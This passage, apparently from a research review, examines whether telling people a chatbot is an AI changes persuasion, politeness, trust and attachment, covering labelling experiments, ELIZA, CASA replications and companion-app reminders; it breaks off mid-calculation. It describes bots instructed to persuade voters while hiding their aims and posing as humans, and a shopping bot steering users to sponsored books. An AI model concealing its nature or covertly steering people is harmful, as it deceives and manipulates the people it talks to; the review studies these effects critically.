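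A bot meant to pass for human in a chat needs similar limits, because no one can type 300 words in a second. So the bots that a label would expose are probably less persuasive than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. They would still match some of the best debaters in the world, and a campaign could run thousands of them at once.

The experiment also couldn't measure whether a label makes people leave, because participants had to complete two rounds of chat before continuing the survey. On the sales and dispatch calls, some people cut the conversation short or didn't answer after disclosure. A voter who did the same would not hear the argument.

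### When the label is news

Written messages are a better test of labeling, because readers often can't tell who wrote them and so learn something from the label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and attributed it to an "expert AI model", a human policy expert or nobody. Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it.

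The label therefore changed what nearly two-thirds of readers believed about the author, but it made no detectable difference to how far the message moved them. The average shift was 9.74 points, and the estimated effect of the label was 0.11. If the label affected only the people whose belief it changed, the effect on them was

0.11 / (0.946 − 0.31) ≈ 0.2 points

with a margin of error from about −2.7 to +3.1. So even these readers probably kept at least 70% of the shift. This is much stronger evidence than the chatbot experiment that finding out about an AI source can leave persuasion intact.

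However, the study tested a rather favourable label, since "Expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is an endorsement as well as a disclosure. The researchers had also corrected the messages' factual errors and chosen policies on which few people had firm views. The results also hint at a small preference for human authors. Among readers who believed the labels, those who saw the AI label shifted 1.8 points less than those who saw the human one, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older readers showed a clearer preference for the human author.

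In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds, described to each participant, at random, as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two descriptions.

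It is less certain whether participants believed the description. The word "expert" only implied a human, and the researchers had to infer what people thought from comments at the end. In the expert group, 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI and 34% wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of that group (47.5% against 42.7%), perhaps because some found the story implausible. The result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out kept their belief, and when they left out those who suspected an AI. The second check is weaker, because leaving people out after the conversation undoes some of the randomisation.

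Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000, meaning that a simple model that ignored the description predicted the data that much better than a fuller one. This figure is less decisive than it sounds because the fuller model had six extra terms, covering the description, the bot's tone and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If the evidence were spread evenly across those terms, it would come to about nine to one against each, which is respectable but not overwhelming evidence against an effect of the description.

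### Experiments that find an effect

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from much the same procedure. The researchers recruited Americans and Britons with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, who each debated a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. People who knew that their partner was an AI became 7.1 points less confident in the theory. Those who believed they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker became about 13 points less confident. The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought people would feel less threatened by a machine, but participants found the supposed human more neutral.

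The deception was elaborate, with backstories, delayed replies, occasional spelling mistakes and a study that opened only in office hours. Even so, 87 people, roughly a third of those told they were talking to a human, doubted it, and the researchers excluded them. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade of anything, so excluding them may have raised the group's average. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average for everyone told they were talking to a human would fall to just under 9 points, and its difference from the AI group's 7.1 could be due to chance. If the 87 had moved as far as the AI group did, a gap of about 4 points would remain.

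Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from the earlier result: health matters more to people personally, and attitudes toward AI have become more negative. Their study's more convincing deception may also have contributed. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, between 45% and 79% of the expert group took their partner for a human. If that belief added six points of persuasion, the group averages would have differed by only three to five points, which is easier to miss. In an interview reported by Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin said the result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

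The kind of human a bot pretends to be may also matter. In *Artificial Influence?*, an experiment with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, ChatGPT reduced their certainty more when they thought they were talking to an expert than when they thought they were talking to a fellow survey respondent. When it was identified as ChatGPT, it did about as well as when it was presented as a fellow respondent. A bot that poses as a doctor may therefore lose more influence by disclosing what it is than one that poses as another voter, because it also loses the authority of an expert. But Ballot and colleagues found their effect with students and trainees, so authority can't be the whole explanation.

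Some of the older evidence for a penalty on AI sources comes from ratings of how persuasive arguments seemed, not from changes in people's views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages are a poor guide to how much those messages sway them.

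Labels do reduce belief in AI-generated pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling posts lowered belief in the claims their images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence largely because a camera was there, so learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence. A statistic about housing costs is equally true or false whoever quotes it, which may be why labels have so little effect on fact-based arguments. If so, labels would probably matter more for a bot that relied on an invented life story.

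### Telling people what the bot is for

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the bot's intent by showing people its instructions cut persuasion by 6.8 points, about half. The disclosure didn't drive people away, and those who saw it wrote slightly more messages than those who saw nothing. They also argued back more, both in the chat and, by their own account, silently. They rated the conversation as more manipulative but weren't significantly angrier. About a fifth of them didn't recall the disclosure afterwards. The researchers estimate that it cut persuasion by 8.6 points among people who did take it in.

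These results fit a well-known theory that people resist persuasion when they recognise it. Disclosing the bot's intent probably worked partly as a reminder, by making a suspicion that many people already had harder to ignore. People who saw no label scored about 4.6 out of 7 on a scale of how aware they had been that the bot was trying to influence them, and the disclosure raised this by only about 0.6. However, some people in the no-label group may have worked it out only during the chat.

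If so, a much vaguer warning might also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side their bot would argue for made no detectable difference, although the estimates were too rough to exclude a moderate one.

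The 48% figure depends on how the results are averaged. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or persuasion strategy and then pooled the percentages. In points, their pooled reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 without a warning. The change without a warning is also uncertain, because the bots mostly argued against people's first answers, and people who start with an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. The warning clearly reduced the bots' influence, but the estimate that it cut it by half is less certain here than in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

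General warnings about AI don't always help. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. In Orchinik and Rand's study, by contrast, persuasion fell but trust in AI didn't fall significantly. Perhaps it is more useful to tell people that a system may be serving someone's interests than to tell them it may be unreliable.

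The result for shopping is less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with the help of a bot that steered them toward randomly chosen "sponsored" titles. Without disclosure, 61.2% chose one of these. When the researchers warned people that the bot would promote some books and marked those books as sponsored, 55.5% still did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the published error estimates suggest that the true reduction is probably no more than about 12 points. Only 22.4% chose a sponsored book when they used ordinary search results that placed those books near the top, so disclosure left most of the bot's influence in place.

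The shoppers may have had less reason to resist than someone defending a view on policy, since a person choosing a free book may be happy to take a suggestion. The warning "Some products will be promoted" is also milder than "this chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". But many people don't seem to have connected the sponsored label with the bot's behaviour, since most of those who saw it failed to identify which books the bot had favoured.

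### Limits and costs of intent disclosure

A disclosure written by a bot's deployer is reliable only if the deployer is honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their bot's real instructions because they had written them. A covert campaign would publish nothing, or instructions that sound harmless, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's avoids this problem because a school or messaging service could give it without the campaign's help. However, a warning about chatbots is useful only to people who know they are talking to one. A plain AI label that changes nothing by itself could therefore still make the warning useful to people who would otherwise take the bot for a human.

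Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure of the bot's aim, method and secrecy order together, so it's unclear which part caused the effect. The secrecy order may have been especially damaging, because it showed people that the campaign meant to hide something. If a campaign left that order out of the bot's instructions, the disclosure would be milder and might have less effect. Each participant also saw the disclosure in only one conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that its effect could fade with repetition.

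Less persuasion also may not mean better judgment. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the bot's claims in this experiment as accurate, so the disclosure mostly helped people resist true, if one-sided, information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows more directly how a warning can backfire. The researchers instructed a bot to stay truthful while correcting economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. When they told people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the bot corrected 28% less of the misconception. Among people who had held it strongly, 22% reversed their view, compared with 34% without the warning. Like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, those who were warned wrote and argued more, but they were mostly defending a misconception.

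A campaign also loses approval when it is open about its aims. People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Some of that may have been a fair response to the secrecy order. But in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey experiment with 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain, people also disapproved of campaigns that were open from the start. They judged outreach less acceptable, and trusted the organisation behind it less, when it aimed to persuade instead of inform. They reacted the same way when a chatbot would conduct the outreach instead of a human.

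This seems to conflict with the chat experiment, where the AI label alone did the campaign no harm. The results probably differ because the survey compared a bot with a human, while the chat experiment compared a labelled bot with an unlabelled one that nearly everyone had already recognised as a bot. Any dislike of AI campaigning would therefore have affected both chat groups. A campaign whose bot passes for human can avoid that dislike as long as nobody finds out, and Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, warns that falling trust in AI would strengthen the incentive to present AI-written messages as human.

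## Treating a known machine as a person

People who know they are talking to a bot may still respond to it much as they would to a person. That would help explain why an AI label made so little difference to political persuasion, and it would limit what any notice could achieve. Researchers have made versions of this claim since the 1960s. Experiments support the claim that people apply some social habits to machines, but contradict the stronger claim that they treat machines and people alike.

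### ELIZA's users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the oldest bot in the Turing tests described earlier. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence around them. One rule could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without any representation of what unhappiness is. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask a patient to explain almost anything without seeming ignorant. Weizenbaum thought users helped create the impression of understanding by crediting the program with knowledge and insight it lacked.

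Weizenbaum's most famous example is his secretary, who had watched him build the program and asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). Yet after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. At the time he took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In a 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston (2024) quote, he wrote more darkly of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

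The anecdote is poor evidence of a delusion. The secretary wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, and someone writing in a diary might ask for the same. She may have found it easier to type personal things because only a machine would read them. Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role, so some of the involvement he saw came from users following his instructions.

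According to IEEE Spectrum, users' sense of intimacy persisted after Weizenbaum told them how the program worked and that it understood nothing, which is a better sign that knowledge did not dispel the effect. He had expected the opposite in his 1966 paper, writing that once someone explains such a program "its magic crumbles away". But he also wrote in that paper, as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His informal demonstrations therefore included both people who knew ELIZA was a program and people who doubted it.

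### The politeness experiment

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University began running controlled experiments on social responses to computers. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did. The group's best-known experiment, reported in *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), tested whether people extend the same courtesy to a computer.

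Thirty students each worked with a text-only computer that acted as a tutor. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what they already knew, and then set 12 multiple-choice questions. After marking the test, it told every student that they had got the same eight questions right, whatever they had answered, and that it had taught them well.

The students then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "friendly". Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. The first group gave an average rating of 5.6, and the second gave 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers had predicted because polite answers tend to be more alike than honest ones. The paper group also gave lower ratings than the first, and a second experiment with 30 people and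 talking computers had the same result.

The researchers removed nearly everything that might make the computer seem human. It had no name or face, and it called itself "this computer" instead of "I". The students used computers every day, and many could program. People in these experiments denied being polite to a machine.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed such results to a habit of "mindlessly" applying social rules to computers without believing that a computer is a person. Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves traced the habit to evolution. For most of human history, they argued, only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically to anything that gives social signals. They expected this of everyone, including experienced computer users. If they were right, a notice that a machine is a machine would do little to change these responses, because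 the responses don't depend on believing it is a person.

### Whether familiarity ends the effect

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, using the original script. (CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the theory that grew out of Nass's work.) This time the average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or on another one.

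The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Heyselaar's data rule out anything close to that but are compatible with a small politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students in the original study knew computers as tools for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them. But the replication doesn't show whether the effect has faded or was never so large. The original study had only ten people in each group, so chance could have inflated its result.

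Heyselaar also raises the possibility that today's participants assume all computers are connected, and so were polite on both machines. Both averages were close to the original polite score of 5.6, not the blunter 4.5, but Dutch participants thirty years later might give higher ratings in general. Repeating the original experiment's test of a group that answered on paper would have helped settle this, but Heyselaar left it out.

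The wider evidence that social responses fade is mixed. Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage within three weeks. Heyselaar also argues that earlier experiments tended to find social responses when the technology was new and not when it was familiar. But Heyselaar classified the technologies after the results were known, and counted a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar, though few people can have talked to one by then.

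Even if people stopped being polite to desktop computers, they may not stop being polite to bots. Heyselaar's computer gave people the same signals as the one in the 1990s, so the experiment tested whether people get used to a machine that stays the same. Bots can now converse fluently and speak in voices that laugh and hesitate. Nass expected people to respond more socially to machines with more such features, and a text-only tutor had very few.

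Language models are no longer a novelty. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 65% of American adults had used one in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* (Reinecke) describes a survey in which reading real ChatGPT transcripts made people more inclined to see human qualities in the model, and the effect was strongest among frequent users. The novelty theory predicts the opposite, because if familiarity with chatbots in general were enough to end social responses, frequent users should show them least. Reinecke's survey doesn't show that use increases the tendency, since people who already see a bot as human-like may use it more.

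Familiarity might also change social responses instead of ending them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposed revision of Nass's theory, in which people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually develop separate habits for them. Someone who types "please" to a chatbot but never makes small talk with it may be following such a habit.

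### Comparing a known bot with a person

Nass's politeness experiment compared one computer with another, so it could show that people are polite to computers, but not that they are as polite to computers as to people. Testing that requires giving participants the same conversation and telling some that their partner is a computer and others that it is a person.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) asked 130 students to imagine being stranded in a desert after a plane crash, rank 12 objects by their usefulness for survival and discuss the ranking by text with a partner. They told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was a student next door. In both cases it was the same program, which chose its replies from one set of scripted comments.

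| | Partner described as a computer | Partner described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds spent on each comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Relationship statements per conversation | 2.8 | 11.9 |

The relationship statements included compliments, personal remarks, questions such as "What do you think?" and a few hostile comments. Students who thought their partner was a person made over four times as many as those who thought it was a computer. They also wrote more, but that explains little of the gap. Over 12 comments, the rates work out at about 2.8 statements per hundred words with a supposed person and 0.8 with a supposed computer. Two coders who didn't know what each student believed guessed it correctly from the transcript 79% of the time.

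The researchers excluded ten students who suspected that their human partner wasn't real, and two who suspected that the computer was a person. Those ten might have behaved less sociably, but they are too few to account for a fourfold difference.

Students rated the partner as equally expert under both descriptions, so the description changed how they treated it socially but not how much they thought it knew about survival. Similarly, in the experiments on persuasion and debt collection, facts from a bot persuaded people about as much as ever, but a promise to a bot did not bind them.

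Other comparisons have found similar results. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer described as human than one described as a computer. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people showed robots less consideration than they showed humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

Some customer services put a chatbot and human employees behind a single chat window, so that the bot handles what it can and staff take over the rest. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test outside a laboratory, a field experiment, along with an online experiment. Both reversed the usual disclosure by telling some customers that people were involved as well as a bot. Those customers wrote more as they would to a person. The chatbot could then handle fewer requests by itself, so the employees had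 more work.

The customers who were not told about the staff must therefore have been writing differently than they would to a person. Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the change to customers' concern about the impression they make once they think a human may be reading.

These services also show how a truthful AI notice can mislead. A customer who sees only the word "chatbot" may confide something they would not want an employee to read, so they need to know about the human as much as about the bot.

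People may also lose some restraint when they know there is nobody to hurt. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, describe a study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky, in which insults and sexual comments were far more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between people. But the abuse was unlike the curses people direct at a broken tool, and the researchers concluded that people treat talking computers as "something not quite an object and yet not quite human". Lima and Morisseau add that some of the abuse may be play, and that there is little evidence that people who insult bots go on to treat other people worse.

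### How voice and wording affect trust

Human-like design can affect how far people trust a machine's answers, even when they know they are using a machine. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Everyone received the same prepared answers, but some people only read them, while others also heard a synthetic voice. The answers began "Here's what I found" for some people and "Here's what the system found" for others.

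Adding a voice made people see the system as more human-like and rate its answers more accurate, although the answers were identical. The word "I" made no difference to how human-like the system seemed, and its effect on trust depended on the topic. When the system said "I", people judged its advice on medications more accurate and less risky, but its career advice less accurate and riskier. Since "I" appeared only in a stock opening phrase, many people may not have noticed it.

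Neither feature changed how trustworthy people rated the system overall, or had a general effect on whether they would check its answers elsewhere. People who saw the system as more human also rated it as more trustworthy. But the voice made the system seem more human without raising that rating, so the link may come from differences between people rather than from the design. The voice and prepared answers date from an early stage of language models, and a current voice bot might have larger effects.

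### Seeing a mind in a chatbot

In a study that Reinecke describes, 67% of people attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT, meaning they thought there is something it is like to be ChatGPT. That 67% includes people who thought it only faintly conscious.

More recently, Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reported that 68% of Americans agreed that non-human entities, "e.g., animals, nature, or robots", experience feelings. This figure measures something different from the previous one, because someone who thinks dogs have feelings could agree without thinking that any chatbot does.

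Reinecke argues that people may be unable to resist seeing minds in chatbots. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes, and all but one viewer described the shapes as if they had intentions, such as to chase or escape. One explanation is that our ancestors were safer mistaking the wind for a predator than mistaking a predator for the wind. Language may be an especially strong sign of a mind, because even babies treat communication as evidence that something can act on purpose.

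The film also shows why people's descriptions are an uncertain guide to their beliefs. Viewers who said that a triangle was chasing a circle presumably knew they were watching shapes. People who say that a chatbot "wants" or "understands" something may likewise be using the most convenient words for its behaviour.

Some people do mean it literally, however, even when they know the system is a machine. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) discusses an article in which the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious. Dawkins knew Claude was a machine, and his suggestion was about what a machine might be capable of.

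### What "perceived as human" can mean

Someone who "perceives a bot as human" may believe that it is human, attribute a mind to it, have feelings toward it or merely be polite to it. These responses can occur separately, and disclosing that the bot is a machine affects them differently.

An AI notice directly corrects only the mistaken belief that a bot is human. This belief is also the most clearly harmful of the four, because it exposes people to impersonation and leads them to make allowances for someone who does not exist. Nass's students did not hold it, and by Weizenbaum's account neither did his secretary, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how well a notice works on people who do.

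Telling people that they are talking to a bot doesn't settle whether it has a mind. A notice could add that the bot has no feelings, but people like Dawkins would dispute that, and Reinecke doubts that even good design can fully overcome the tendency to see a mind. Believing that a bot has a mind can do harm by leading people to trust its answers too much or make sacrifices for its sake. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tested a language model at Google, became convinced that it was sentient and was being denied its rights, and Google later fired him. But if a system did have experiences, denying that it had them would be the more harmful mistake.

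People can have feelings for a machine without believing it is a person, just as they weep over characters in novels. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 31% of those who used AI for social or emotional purposes considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% called the relationship "more complicated" than that. Such users can't learn much from a notice that the chatbot is a machine. Their feelings aren't necessarily bad for them either, as 59% of AI companion users agreed that AI gave them the support they needed. The harm depends on what follows from the feelings, such as whether the user withdraws from other people or a company exploits the attachment to sell something. Those risks are greater in long relationships with companion chatbots.

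Politeness is the easiest of the four to reduce, as the loan customers showed by becoming curt once they knew the caller was a bot. There is usually little reason to reduce it, because saying "thank you" to a machine takes almost no effort. But politeness can distort information. If people still behave like Nass's students, a company whose bot asks customers to rate its own service will get kinder answers than one that asks in a separate survey. Politeness can also keep people on a sales call they would like to end, and a notice that the caller is a bot lets them hang up without feeling rude.

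## Companion chatbots: reminders to people who already know

People who open a companion app usually know they will be talking to a bot. Replika, an app designed for friendships and romances with a chatbot, advertises itself as AI. By mid-2024 it had more than 30 million registered users, and Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, had over 28 million active users a month (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Her*). In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

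New York and California now require companion chatbots to remind some or all of their users repeatedly that the chatbot is not human. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may fail and may harm the people they are meant to protect.

### The argument against reminders

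In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo argues that reminders that a companion is not human could strengthen the attachment they are supposed to weaken. Users already know that it is not human, and they become attached to it anyway. Some confide in it because they expect a non-human not to judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminders could also distress people who feel they have nobody else.

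The evidence is much better for the first steps of this argument than for the last ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users know the companion is a bot | Interviews and users' own accounts |
| They become attached anyway | Interviews and experiments |
| Some confide because it is a bot | Users' accounts; one experiment found no such effect |
| Confiding deepens attachment | Long-standing research on people; mixed results with bots |
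| A reminder makes people confide more | Conjecture |
| A reminder distresses isolated people | Conjecture based on interviews and individual cases |

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo acknowledge these gaps in their opinion paper. Their most defensible claim is that legislators have required reminders without good evidence that the reminders work.

### Attachment to a known bot

In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius told Kokal (2026) that an earlier study Laestadius co-wrote had found Replika users who had long friendships and romances with the bot while "fully aware of its status". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites similar findings from two other studies. In one, Replika users described something like a human friendship, and in the other, distressed and isolated users formed attachment bonds. Such studies show that people can become attached to a bot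 they know is a bot, but not how often this happens, because the participants were already users.

Experiments fill part of that gap. In their main trial, Kirk and colleagues assigned the 2,028 adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and encouraged a relationship, joking, claiming to have feelings and telling stories about themselves, while others were cold and formal. People who talked to the warm versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Across all versions, this sadness grew by about 2 points a week, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the bot.

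Attachment is not inevitable, though. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming. People who seek out a companion presumably differ from those assigned one in a study.

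### Whether confiding deepens the attachment

If people confide in a bot because it is a bot, they should reveal more when they know it is one. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this. German students and an unseen partner took turns answering eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friend. The partner's answers came from either real students or a language model playing fictional ones. Regardless of the truth, the researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI.

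The description did not change the share of participants' words that were about themselves, their emotions or other people. Those who thought they were writing to an AI wrote answers about 8% shorter, so if anything they revealed slightly less. But a human partner in this experiment was an anonymous stranger, who was very unlikely to gossip to the participant's friends. A teenager choosing between a chatbot and a classmate has a much stronger reason to prefer the chatbot, because the classmate could easily tell people they both know.

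Confiding is also less certain to lead to attachment with bots than with people. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss emotional and personal topics or to debate British policy. The emotional conversations raised reliance on the bot by 8.6 points, and the gap widened over the month. But the measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the bot between sessions, which someone who has been debating policy has less reason to want. The emotional conversations also made people feel better understood and more comfortable sharing personal information, but the researchers do not list sadness at parting, their main measure of attachment, among the gains.

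*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found little sign that confiding in a bot keeps people using it. The study followed up 439 Character.AI users, 108 of whom had stopped using it. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to continue (odds ratio 1.95), but how much they had disclosed made no reliable difference. The intensive users later disclosed more, so heavy use may lead to confiding, as well as confiding to heavy use. The study tracked continued use, which doesn't necessarily mean that people were attached to the app.

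A bot's self-disclosure may matter more for closeness than the user's. Among the students whom Kleinert and colleagues told they had a human partner, those whose partners disclosed more felt closer to them, but closeness had no significant link with the students' own self-disclosure. The language model disclosed more than the real students did, although it invented everything it disclosed.

Even if confiding deepens attachment, a reminder might not make people confide more. Someone who already knows the companion is a bot gets no new reason to trust it with a secret. The reminder could only bring the old reason to mind, and it might equally bring to mind reasons not to confide. Campos-Castillo points out that companion platforms lack the legal duties of confidentiality that bind therapists. A reminder that mentioned this would give users a reason to confide less.

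### Whether a reminder could do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could distress users, partly because of what researchers have called the "bittersweet paradox": people draw support from a bot and are sad that it is not a person. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" for lack of anyone else. This user had that painful thought without a reminder, but the remark doesn't show whether reminders would make it more frequent or more painful.

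Laestadius also told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after the bot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of users' posts, found that people who described their bot as a partner, soulmate or family member were deeply distressed when it was discontinued or changed. But users in these cases lost the companion they knew, whereas a line of text from the company leaves the companion unchanged. A reminder in which the bot drops its character would be closer to these cases, so it may matter whether the reminder comes from the bot or appears separately on the screen.

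The most serious claim is that a reminder could lead a vulnerable person to try to "join" the bot by suicide. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, one young person who died had expressed such a wish in a final message. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who had repeatedly written a phrase from an online community about moving to other realities, but says it is unclear whether that interest contributed to their chatbot use or both came from other distress. These cases can't show what a reminder would have done, but they are a good reason not to send an automatic one to somebody in crisis. Laestadius wants research on when to pause reminders.

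How much benefit a reminder could spoil also depends on how much the companion helps, and trial results conflict. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 new university students in which two weeks with a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to psychological or social health after a month.

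Any relief may also be brief. Deng and colleagues had 102 experienced users chat with role-play characters for a week and then stop for a week. Those who started the study depressed, lonely or anxious felt better while chatting, but some had worse symptoms of depression after they stopped. The study had no comparison group, so the worsening may have been the ordinary course of their symptoms rather than an effect of losing the bot.

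### What an AI label does to a comforting reply

An AI label makes comforting words less comforting, even if knowing that a chatbot is a bot doesn't prevent attachment to it. Early evidence came from *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), which varied both who had written a supportive message and who the recipient thought had written it. AI messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard once they realised that a message came from an AI. According to a later study, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, correctly labelled AI and human messages did equally well in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment, so the label removed the AI's advantage.

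Rubin and colleagues tested the label's effect on a much larger scale in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). In nine studies, 6,282 people described emotional situations and received AI-generated replies, some of which the researchers attributed to a human. People found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The preference held across different reply lengths, response delays and models. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that a supposed human had used AI also rated the reply lower.

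The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which makes sense because "I feel for you" means less coming from something that may feel nothing. Fact-based political arguments, by contrast, lost little or nothing when labeled as AI.

The penalty is fairly small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when they thought it came from an AI. This means a random reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no penalty, and reports that people may rate AI-written support as highly as human support or higher.

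### Why attachment can survive the label

These experiments compare a reply labelled "AI" with the same reply labelled "human". Replika users never see a reply labelled "human". They knew when they signed up that the replies came from a machine, so any value the replies lose for that reason was lost before the users became attached. A reminder can't lower the value again for the same reason unless the user had stopped taking it into account.

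The results of Kleinert and colleagues show how this could work over a conversation. Participants rated their closeness to the partner by choosing among nine pictures of two overlapping circles. After the personal questions, those who thought they had an AI partner averaged 3.72 and those who thought they had a human partner 4.17. But closeness had grown in both groups, by about 1.03 points with a supposed AI and 1.21 with a supposed human. So of the final gap of 0.45 points,

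1.21 − 1.03 = 0.18

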